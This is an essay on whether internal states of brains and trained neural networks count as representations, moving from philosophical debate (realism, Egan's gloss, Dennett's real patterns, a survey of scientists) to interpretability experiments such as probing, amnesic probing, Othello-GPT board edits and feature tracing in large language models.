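The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish misrepresentation, because an agent with no representations also fails to represent its situation adequately. Someone who thought Alice was acting from habit, without any inner representation of the bus, could accept all five steps. Bielecka and Miłkowski allow that habitual actions can be instrumentally rational. Their general reply to opponents is that anyone who rejects representations must explain how agents could be rational without them. That demand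 is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that no such explanation exists.

Bielecka and Miłkowski need a further argument to get from Alice's belief to states inside her brain, and they turn to learning for it. When an agent fails, adjusts and then does better, they hold that its representation has become more accurate. They concede that simple tracking, as when a bacterium follows a chemical, may need no representation, and that some control systems adjust their models through feedback without being sensitive to what the models are about. The clearest cases of representation are systems that check a model against several sources of feedback. Bielecka and Miłkowski also rely on Conant and Ashby's theorem, but it gives them little support, since an optimal regulator may ignore its surroundings.

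Their distinction matters for trained networks. During ordinary training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It doesn't check whether any internal state matches the world. DroNet improved this way, so its improvement alone doesn't show that p represents anything. A robot that found a landmark in the wrong place and corrected its map, without changing its motor settings, would be a much better example, because the correction would depend on what the robot had got wrong.

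### Vehicles that work like maps

A map can be wrong about one thing and right about everything else. If it shows Rome north of Paris, travellers between the two will set off in the wrong direction, but they can still use it to get from Paris to Lyon. According to the structural version of realism, some internal states work the same way. Lee and Calder (2023) defend this view in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* and cite the rat's hippocampus as an example. The firing rates of its place cells, and the strength of the connections between them, correspond to distances in the rat's surroundings.

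Lee and Calder adopt four conditions from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski. First, the vehicle must share a structure with its target, so that relations among its parts correspond to relations among the target's parts. Second, the system must use this correspondence to guide its actions, and a better match should make success more likely. Third, the vehicle must be usable when its target is absent, as when someone in Buenos Aires uses a map of Tokyo to plan a trip. Fourth, the system must be able to detect errors in the vehicle, for example when an action fails. Lee and Calder treat these conditions as enough for representation, but allow for other kinds of representation.

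Structural representations, such as maps, make it easier to see how content could affect behavior. Moving Rome on a map changes both what the map represents and where its user goes. This appeals to philosophers who want to explain thinking through the physical parts of a mechanism and to count representations among those parts.

If representations are parts of a mechanism, researchers should be able to observe them. Piccinini and Thompson (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that neuroscientists routinely observe them. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Marco Facchin argues that only structural representations fit a mechanistic explanation, and that nobody has observed one in a brain. Philosophers who want both mechanisms and representations would therefore have to give up one.

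Facchin considers several candidates. A single neuron's response has no obvious parts that could correspond to the parts of an object. The brain's touch area looks more promising, because neighbouring patches of it respond to neighbouring parts of the body. But neurons affect behaviour through their connections and responses, so their positions may not matter. Hartmann and colleagues sent signals from a ring of infrared sensors to the touch area of rats' brains. The wiring followed the body layout in some rats and was scrambled in others. All the rats learned to tell the infrared lights apart, but those with scrambled wiring learned more slowly. The experiment isn't conclusive, because it changed which inputs the neurons received as well as the layout.

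In the hippocampus, the relevant relation between cells is that one tends to activate another, and this does affect behaviour. Facchin objects that these cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events, so they don't correspond one-to-one to places. He accepts that a map can have a few such faults, but thinks they are too common in the brain for the structure to count as a map.

One could instead look for structure in all the responses a brain region can produce. Similar objects often evoke similar responses, so the set of responses mirrors relations among the objects. But the region can't produce all those responses at once, so no single physical vehicle has the structure. Shea's definition avoids this problem by allowing a structural representation to be a collection of representations. Facchin answers that such a collection is an abstract set, so it can't be part of a mechanism,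 which has only concrete parts.

His case against the touch area is fairly strong, but his case against the hippocampus depends on reading the first condition strictly. If changing the connections between place cells changed a rat's route as a map would predict, the structure would help explain the rat's success and failure even if the same cells also responded to smells. Lee and Calder require only as much correspondence as the task needs. A machine can meet the condition even when it is read strictly. In Toto, each landmark has its own group of finite state machines, and all the links exist at once. But Toto's designer built it that way, and learning seldom produces such clearly separated parts.

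### Contents without separate parts

Burnston thinks untidy parts are a problem for Shea too, because Shea's algorithm needs distinct vehicles with distinct contents. Burnston rejects this view, which is called algorithmic homuncularism, and his main evidence is an experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013). Monkeys watched a field of coloured dots, and a cue indicated whether to respond to the dots' main colour or main direction of movement. Most of the prefrontal neurons the team recorded responded to some mixture of colour, movement, the cue and the monkey's choice.

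The team therefore treated the whole population's activity as a point moving through a space, and looked for directions in that space that tracked each variable. When movement was relevant, it pushed the point towards one choice or the other, while colour moved the point but not towards either choice. When colour was relevant, the pattern reversed.

Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network on the same task to find out how this might work. For each cue, the network had a separate line of states, running from one choice to the other, where its activity could settle. A brief pulse of irrelevant information pushed the activity off the line, but the activity then returned to where it had been. A pulse of relevant information left the activity closer to one of the choices.

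Shea interprets the result as involving one vehicle for the cue and another that varies with both colour and movement. Processing then turns these into a single signal that drives the choice. Burnston replies that nothing in the data favours this division. Colour and movement could just as well have separate vehicles, or all three variables could share one. The processing has no clear stages either, since the population has a position along every direction at every moment. Shea argues that his division explains more than grouping everything together. Burnston thinks this shows at most that the division is a useful way to describe the process.

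Another of Burnston's examples shows that a supposed stage can be a by-product. The activity of some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex correlates with the value of the option a monkey chooses. One model treated this "chosen value" as calculated from the value of each option. Hunt and colleagues found that the population's activity rose faster on high-value trials. Once they accounted for this, chosen value explained nothing further about the neurons' responses.

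Burnston remains a realist but sets a weaker requirement. A system has distinct vehicles for different contents if changes in those contents affect its dynamics in different ways that help it perform its task. The vehicles can share all their neurons. Colour and movement meet this requirement in Mante and colleagues' experiment because each affects the neural population differently.

This weaker realism can still explain errors. Suppose the cue indicates that the monkey should judge movement, but the population is in the arrangement for colour. The monkey's choice should then follow the dots' colour, so it will be right when colour and movement indicate the same response and often wrong when they don't. This prediction doesn't require a separate "cue" part.

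Harding's tests also survive, because her vehicles are patterns of activation and she accepts that one pattern can carry several contents. Overlap makes them harder to carry out, since the researcher has to change one content without changing the others. Burnston's argument therefore counts more against Shea's picture of an algorithm with separate parts than against the claim that accuracy explains success. But the vehicles he defends are closely tied to what is happening in the environment, and he takes no official stand on contents that a person could put into a sentence, such as Alice's belief that the bus is coming.

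## The case that representation is a useful description chosen by the observer

Harding lets the researcher choose the task by which to judge a network's states, and Burnston suspects that Shea's division of the monkeys' neural activity into separate vehicles is at most a convenient way to describe it. Realists see such choices as a problem because they want facts about the system to settle what its states represent. Other philosophers accept the choices and think that investigators assign contents to internal states for their own purposes, and that these contents need no basis beyond their usefulness.

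### Egan's gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan is the main defender of this view. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she denies that any special relation connects an internal state with what it is about. On her view, the same state could have had a different content, or none at all.

One of Egan's examples is early vision. A mechanism takes in the light intensity at each point of an image, smooths away noise, and outputs the rate at which the intensity changes across the image. Without the smoothing, a row of intensities of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50 would give changes between neighbours of 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0. The mechanism computes a function, and Egan calls the numbers that the function relates the *mathematical contents* of the mechanism's states. She sees little point in asking whether neurons really represent numbers. The function explains what the mechanism does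 because it correctly describes how the mechanism's parts affect one another.

The definition of the function doesn't include edges. To explain how an animal uses the function to find edges, Egan adds facts about the animal's normal surroundings, which she calls the ecological component of the theory. In an ordinary scene, intensity tends to change sharply where one object ends and another begins, so computing the change is a good way to find edges. This explanation doesn't require the 40 to stand for an edge. A theorist who says that it stands for one is adding a *gloss*, an informal description that serves some purpose of their own.

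One purpose of the gloss is to sort the mechanism's responses into correct ones and mistakes. Suppose a shadow with a crisp outline falls across a blank wall. The mechanism computes the change in intensity correctly and outputs 40 again, which is a mistake only if the number stands for the edge of an object. We want to call it a mistake because we started by asking how animals see the layout of a scene, which they can get right or wrong, and the gloss connects the causal account to that question.

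The content can therefore change with the question. Activity in a frog's visual system, for example, correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. Egan thinks a theorist may choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how the process helps it survive, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works. DroNet's collision number can also be read in more than one way. An engineer checking the training data might read it as how closely a frame resembles those labelled 1, while one planning a flight might read it as how near an obstacle is. If the labellers had marked every hedge as clear, a low number in front of a hedge would be correct on the first reading and wrong on the second, and Egan wouldn't have to choose between them.

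A reader of Egan's summary objected that the theorist's purposes shape more than the gloss. The processes in a frog could be described purely as chemistry, so calling them a "prey-catching mechanism" is already an interpretation. Egan answered that the thing to be explained is described in terms of what the animal sees or knows, but that the explanation need not be. She is right. A watchmaker can explain why a clock tells the right time by describing its springs and gears, without supposing that any gear knows the time. But Egan also grants that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic, so the theorist's interests help decide which facts go into the ecological component as well as which gloss to use.

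Egan is a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content, a pairing that Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call "uneasy bedfellows". One source of unease is how researchers find vehicles. Mante and colleagues located directions in their monkeys' neural activity by looking for activity that tracked colour, movement and choice. If the investigator's interests fix the contents, they also influence which vehicles the investigator finds.

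### Dennett's bars

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asked when a pattern is really there and when it only seems to be. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars, but it also printed some dots in the wrong color at random. Below are one clean row and one with nine wrong dots, where # is black.

```
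##########..........##########..........##########..........##########..........##########
###.######..#.......######.###.......#..#.########....#.....########.#.#........#####.####
```

The amount of noise varied from frame to frame. In one frame the bars were almost perfect. Two others had 25 per cent noise, with different dots wrong in each. The last had so much noise that nobody could tell it from a random scatter.

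Dennett decides which frames contain a pattern by imagining that he has to send each one to somebody else. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions is much shorter, because naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits and the whole list takes about 90. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, naming each one would take more than 2,000 bits, but a code that exploits the fact that most dots are right needs only about 730. If half are wrong, even the best code for the exceptions needs 900 bits, so describing the bars doesn't shorten the message.

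By Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Observers therefore choose among existing patterns rather than create them, and they also choose how to treat the noise. One person may want to know every dot that doesn't fit the bars, another may want to know only that a quarter of the dots don't fit, and a third may care only about the bars.

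Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a pattern. Jones treats the pattern as plain bars with some noise and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in the noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to calculate more. If a correct bet wins a dollar and a wrong bet loses one, Jones earns an average of 50 cents a bet when he is wrong a quarter of the time, and Brown earns 90 cents when he is wrong 5 per cent of the time. But if Jones can place two bets while Brown works out one, Jones earns more. Brown may think that his pattern is real and Jones's is an illusion, but Jones can reply that he couldn't make money by betting on an illusion.

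Dennett then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. An observer could predict every cell perfectly by applying the rule through hundreds of thousands of steps. But an observer who realises that the grid is playing chess can instead work out a good move and predict the pattern of cells that will signal it. This prediction is riskier, because the program may play badly, or stray patterns of cells may drift in and break the machine.

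The causal account in this example is complete, but reading the grid as a chess player is still useful. Describing the bars saved length, whereas the chess reading mainly saves calculation, because the rule and the starting grid are already a short description of everything that will happen. The same is true of a trained network, whose weights already determine its response to any input.

### Models taken from the world

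Dennett's definition doesn't give neuroscientists a method for finding a pattern, which is the main subject of Richmond's account of representation. He argues that representational terms let scientists use a structure from the world as a model of what goes on inside a system.

A mouse that has been foraging can often head straight home by a path it has never taken. Suppose it walks 3 metres east from its nest and then 4 metres north. From these two legs, we can calculate that the nest is 5 metres away, roughly to the southwest. If we think of the mouse's brain as representing distances and directions, we get the causal hypothesis that the brain has states that vary with each leg and combines them much as we combine the legs in the calculation. Experimenters can look for such states. Richmond says that we use the environment to model the brain, which reverses the usual slogan that the brain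 models the environment.

He finds the same practice in research on the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships with gears. Researchers who disagree about how to model its pin and slot argue about which relationship in the sky they represent. Describing the parts as representations helps the researchers whether or not bronze can represent the moon in a philosopher's sense.

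The method fails if it leads to an inaccurate causal model, so the investigator can't apply it successfully to every system. Richmond allows that someone could think of Watt's governor this way, but engineers understand its dynamics without doing so. The method helps most when a system is complex, its task concerns things outside it, and its internal steps follow relations among those things.

Richmond treats misrepresentation as a kind of idealisation. When the brain's face area responds to an electrical outlet, a scientist modelling successful face recognition can set the case aside, as a mineralogist might set aside an imperfect crystal, or include it if it reveals something about the mechanism. This explains why neuroscientists rarely worry about the exact boundary between correct and incorrect responses. The account fits less well with Brooks's robot Allen, which stopped short of its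 target after its wheels slipped. In that case we want to explain the error itself, and we do so by comparing the recorded distance with the real one.

In *Evaluating Neural Representations*, Mazviita Chirimuuta similarly proposes that talk of representation lets scientists skip the intermediate causes of a neural response and focus on the distant object. She leaves open whether neural representations exist and asks what scientists gain from the term. She compares this to explaining a warbler's migration. A change in hormones triggers the flight, but to explain why warblers migrate at all, a biologist goes straight to the food at their destination.

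Coelho Mollo, in *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, objects that the simplification is only a side effect, because cognitive scientists set out to explain how behaviour depends on distant things, and an account of every intermediate cause would explain something else. He also doubts that Chirimuuta can stay neutral about whether representations exist. If they are as fruitful in explanations as she thinks, he argues, that is a reason to believe, cautiously, that they do. Chirimuuta replied that leaving out intermediate causes serves the purpose he describes. She is reluctant to accept realism because she doesn't want neuroscientists to have to justify their terms by fitting them into supposedly more basic sciences, though she added that one could instead treat representational relations as basic.

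Coelho Mollo infers that representations exist from the success of explanations that use them. That inference is reasonable for electrons or viruses, but for representations it faces the job description challenge. The fruitfulness that Chirimuuta describes comes from relating neurons to distant objects, and the claim that a response *depends on* a distant edge already does that without calling the response a representation.

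### How researchers use the word

If "representation" is a tool, the people who use it should have some sense of when it applies. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested this by surveying neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. They sent 14,338 emails, mostly to academics in the United States, and also advertised online. The survey was completed by 736 people, not all of whom were included in the analysis.

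Respondents read about four brain recording studies, in which, for example, activity in the face area rose when a person saw a face. They then rated six descriptions of the activity from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three of the descriptions imply that the activity stands for something: it "represents" the stimulus, "is about" it or "identifies" it. Two are causal, "responds to" and "processes", and the last is "carries information about". Favela and Machery also varied the details of the studies:

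- Whether the activity came from a single neuron or a whole area made very little difference.
- Psychologists agreed more that the activity "represents" faces if it occurred only for faces than if it also occurred for houses. Among neuroscientists the difference was too small to count.
- Telling respondents that a larger network used the activity had no detectable effect on their ratings of "represents".
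- When the face area responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation.

A very large majority said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether a particular response represented its stimulus, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree", with answers clustered around the middle rather than split into two camps. They accepted causal and informational descriptions of the response much more readily.

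Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is probably imprecise, and that scientists may not distinguish representations from natural signs. Smoke is a natural sign of fire, but it can't misrepresent fire as a map can misrepresent a city. They suggest either reforming the concept, by specifying what a representation requires, or eliminating it and describing the brain in causal and informational terms. They don't choose between these options in the 2023 article. In a later discussion, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Favela said he would rather drop the word, while Machery doubted that reforms of scientific terms usually last. By then they had given more weight to the possibility that the vagueness is useful. A loose sense of "gene", for instance, may help molecular and behavioural biologists talk to each other.

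The middling answers don't by themselves show that the concept is confused. A doctor told only that a patient has a cough might neither agree nor disagree that it is pneumonia, despite knowing what pneumonia is. Favela and Machery can point out that information about the larger network didn't help. But Baker notes in *Commentary on Favela and Machery* that they tested only one kind of function, the contribution a part makes to a larger system, and left out what evolution selected the part for. Baker suggests varying the size and evolutionary age of the network, and favours reforming the concept. Richmond's *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), a commentary with the same title as Favela and Machery's paper, questions the assumption that a concept is useful to science only if it sorts brain activity into representations and everything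 else.

In the podcast discussion, Egan said that neuroscientists really have causes and correlations in mind, and add representational talk to connect these with abilities such as seeing and grasping. Machery replied that the respondents were happy with causal terms but hesitated over "represents", so they can't mean the same thing by both. His objection is fair as a point about meaning. The survey also raises a problem for the gloss. Egan thinks a main benefit of assigning content is that it allows for mistakes, but the scientists were reluctant to attribute mistakes. She accepts that they care little about this, and says the benefit is that content links their work to the abilities they want to explain.

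Krakauer suggested that researchers call a correlation a representation when the task seems more cognitive. They rarely say that a sensor in a muscle represents the muscle's position, but they use the word when they find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex. Machery thought this explanation plausible and noted that a text analysis of published papers could test it. If Krakauer is right, the choice of word often depends on where researchers recorded, even when their findings are the same.

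Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend the concept's ambiguity in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*. They think scientists use the concept to look for explanations of perception, memory and decision-making without yet knowing what form successful explanations will take. The relevant states might turn out to be the activity of single neurons, patterns across a network or something else. Fixing a definition now would rule out some of these possibilities before anyone had investigated them. They conclude that research can't proceed without the ambiguity, which also makes conversation across disciplines easier, and that further experiments and debate will have to reduce it.

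Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa deny that scientists can apply the word "representation" however they like. Neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as light, which is why people see spots when they press on their closed eyes. Scientists still say that these neurons represent light, because only the response to light helps to explain vision. The example does show that use of the word has limits. But a reader asked how scientists will recognise success if the concept's goal is still so unspecified, and added that the word contributes nothing to the causal descriptions. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa have a good case against defining the term too early, but they offer less of an answer to someone who suspects that a finished explanation of vision won't need it.

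### Whether usefulness is more than relabelling

That suspicion applies to all these views. Hutto and Myin (2021), in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, argue that if talk of representations is just "convenient labeling", the main reason for positing them disappears. Ramsey similarly argues that if being a representation is a trivial status, the observer-based view is hard to tell from the view that there are no representations, and if it is a substantial one, a realist can define it. Richmond replies that he is describing only what the concept does for scientists, not a status. An ecologist, for example, can explain a fall in fish numbers by a loss of trees, although biologists doubt that "fish" and "tree" have definitions.

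This answer deals with the dilemma but not with relabelling, which concerns what the concept adds. A name is merely a relabelling if it gives no new prediction, explanation or means of control. By that standard, thinking of the mouse's brain as representing distances was not relabelling when it led researchers to a causal model they might not otherwise have found. But once they have the model, they could state it without the word "representation". Richmond measures success by the accuracy of the causal model, so he defends representation better as a means of discovery than as part of what scientists discover.

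This point doesn't refute Dennett's view, because the patterns he describes remain even when the causal account is complete. He imagines a "Free Lunch" sign in a New York restaurant window and a physically identical sign in Tokyo. The New York sign draws a bigger crowd. To predict how changing the sign will affect the crowd, it helps more to know what people will take it to mean than to know its colour or typeface. Dennett concludes that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power.

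On this view, whether a representational description is more than a label depends on the case. Reading the angle of the governor's arms as a speed saves almost no work, since the equations are short and easy to use. Reading Toto's landmark network as a map lets an observer predict its route to any stored place without tracing the messages between its machines. Brooks had complained that an observer can always find some mapping under which a robot's wires encode something. Dennett can agree and ask whether the mapping makes prediction easier or the description shorter. One can calculate this for two communicating modules.

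### When observers disagree

Egan's theorists read the frog's state as "fly" or as "food", but they don't really disagree, because they are answering different questions. In other cases, observers do disagree. Richmond describes activity in the hippocampus that correlates with an animal's location and also with the direction in which it is about to turn. The second correlation arises only because animals drift to one side before they turn. Location therefore accounts for both correlations, and an observer who reads the activity as an intention to turn is wrong.

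Dennett thinks that in other disagreements neither side is uniquely right. Jones and Brown might interpret a person, Ella, in ways that mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions. Each will be right in some of these cases and treat the errors as noise. If neither can improve their interpretation by studying the errors, and both predict well over the years, Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella believes. He doesn't take the same view of astrologers, who have never been able to get rich by betting on the patterns they see, "only by selling the patterns to others".

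This is plausible for two summaries of a person's behaviour, but an investigator can examine a network's internal workings. Dennett admits that a closer look at Ella's brain just before she acted would favour one prediction, but answers that this would mean giving up the level of description both interpreters had chosen. They may have good reasons to stay at that level, but a researcher who has recorded every activation has less excuse to dismiss a failed prediction as noise.

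In the hardest case, the observers predict exactly the same behaviour. Dennett mentions two people who agree on everything a machine will do but interpret it as running different programs, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks there is no answer to which program it is really running. The two observers who interpret DroNet's number differently disagree in the same way about the mislabelled hedge. Both expect a low number and a crash, and no recording from the network would settle whether the number was wrong.

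Hacohen defends a notion of neural representation that depends in this way on what one is trying to explain, and argues that it still allows representations to be wrong. It does, as long as the investigator says what they are trying to explain. A company that wants to avoid hedges can call the number wrong and retrain the network, while an engineer who wants to know whether training worked can call it right, but neither can justify that judgment by the network alone.

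## Whether the receiving module uses the information

The collision number appears in the drone's speed formula, so we don't need an experiment to know that the formula uses it. In a large network, many later modules could read the same activation, and no engineer decided which of them would. So a researcher who finds information about a city's state in an activation doesn't yet know whether the network uses it. This is the first point on which the positions differ. People who count every informative state as a representation need no further evidence, but most of the others want evidence that a later module uses the information.

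### Reading a property with a probe

To test whether a language model's activations carry information about parts of speech, we run the model on sentences in which people have labelled every word, and record the activation at each word in one layer. We then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from these activations, without changing the model. We test the probe on new sentences. A linear probe picks the label with the highest weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and more powerful probes are small neural networks.

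A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself. An activation usually identifies the word it belongs to, so a powerful probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control task to detect this. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label from the 45 parts of speech used in the real task, and keeps that label in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

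On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real grammatical labels right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. Adding the hidden layer therefore raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones. Selectivity can also change which layer of ELMo looks better. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first, but more selective.

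*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the paper concludes that the best model for the control task is a pure memoriser. The control therefore detects a probe that memorises words, but might miss one that infers grammar from context by itself.

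Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. It therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale from 0 to 1.

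Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the property. Even if they do, the probe has, in Baker and colleagues' terms, found information in a usable format, and the network may not use it.

### Removing a property

One way to test whether a module uses information is to remove the information and see whether the network gets worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's final activations, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts words.

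Deleting directions could lower BERT's accuracy regardless of what they encode, so the team also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly. The figures below are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the most common label | Words predicted after removing the property | Words predicted after random removal |
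|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can read phrase boundaries fairly well, yet removing them did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it hurt performance.

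Detailed part of speech provides better evidence of use than grammatical relations, although removing grammatical relations caused the biggest drop in the table. To remove grammatical relations, the method had to delete 738 of the activation's 768 directions, and deleting 738 random ones was nearly as harmful. For detailed part of speech, random deletion did much less damage than removing the tag information. Accuracy also recovered to 92.7 per cent when the team supplied the correct tags separately and retrained the output layer to use them.

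BERT may still use phrase boundaries despite this result. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them, so the last layer no longer needs them. The method also removes only the information that a linear probe can find. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When that word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, slightly more than random deletion did. A claim that information is "unused" therefore has to specify the module and the task.

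### The Othello board

Deleting information shows whether a network needs it, but changing the information is a more specific test because the experimenter can predict what the network should do instead. The best-known early test of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

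In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or E6, and the network was not given the rules or the board. The move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second network, trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four opening moves, still chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time on games outside its training data.

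The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. A probe with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, but roughly 25 per cent when trained on a network with random weights. So the probe could not have computed the board from the moves by itself.

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues chose a disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported the other colour. They then worked out which moves would be legal on the changed board and compared them with the same number of the network's most likely moves. Each legal move the network missed and each illegal move it included counted as an error. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59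 to 0.06. The training games contained no such boards, so the network couldn't have memorised which moves to make on them.

Editing a single layer worked less well, because the next layer partly restored the original disc. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) attributes this to the activations at earlier moves, which still carry information about the real game because the edit doesn't change them. Li and colleagues got their best results by repeating the edit across five layers. An edit can therefore fail even when the network uses the information, if another copy is available.

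Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. Othello-GPT encodes discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, against about 75 per cent for black and white. The edit also became simpler. Adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer changed a disc's owner and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

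The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet editing the board representation late in the game still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so later layers evidently respond to it even when the network may have another way to find the moves. A successful edit shows that a module will use the information, but not that the network would have failed without it.

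Later research has mostly strengthened the original finding. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that Hazineh and colleagues found linear codes for the board even in networks with one layer and one attention head. Many squares can be guessed without working out which discs have flipped, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes' accuracy with that of such guessing. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92 per cent of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy.

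*MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks that learned more than one version of Othello's rules. The probe directions for the standard game and for a variant called DelFlank were only moderately similar, but editing the network's representation of a DelFlank board worked about as well with the standard directions as with DelFlank's own. A researcher who had only compared the directions might have concluded that the network represented the two games' boards separately.

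### From Dallas to Austin

Othello-GPT is small, and its world is a board whose state can be computed from the moves. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried a similar test on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have first identified Texas and then recalled its capital.

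To find out, the team built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and traced how the features affected one another. Features for Dallas activated a group that the team labelled "Texas". This group and another for capitals then made "Austin" more likely. The team also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

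The stand-in could be misleading, so the team tested the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

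Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose the published cases from among the successes. Even in those cases, they capture only a small part of what the model does. The stand-in imitates the model imperfectly and takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger edit.

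### How often the replacement works

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, repeated the test on many cities with Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that gives each word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say the word now or later. If *o* is the direction for the old word and *n* the direction for the new one, both of length 1, the edit changes an activation *h* to

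h − (h·o)o + s|h·o|n

The quantity h·o measures how much of the old word the activation contains. Zahedi and colleagues set s to 4, so if the activation at "Dallas" contained 3 units of "Texas", the edit removed them and added 12 units of "California".

This edit, made at the name of the city, led the model to give the new state's capital for 92 per cent of 40 pairs. With cities around the world and their countries, it worked for 98 per cent. Random edits never worked. Replacing the direction for the city itself, such as Dallas with Oakland, worked for only 65 per cent of the state pairs and 85 per cent of the country pairs. This suggests that later layers mostly use the state or country rather than the city.

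"Texas" also becomes readable through the lens at the last word of the question, "is", where the model produces its answer. But replacing it there gave the new capital for at most 8 per cent of the US pairs and 22 per cent of the others. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy at "Dallas" and doesn't use the copy at "is".

The model does make some use of the copy of the state at the last word of the Dallas question. Replacing Texas with California there made the model output "California", but the model doesn't look up a capital from that copy. Both copies are causal mediators, so an experimenter who checked only whether an edit changed the answer would have missed the difference between them.

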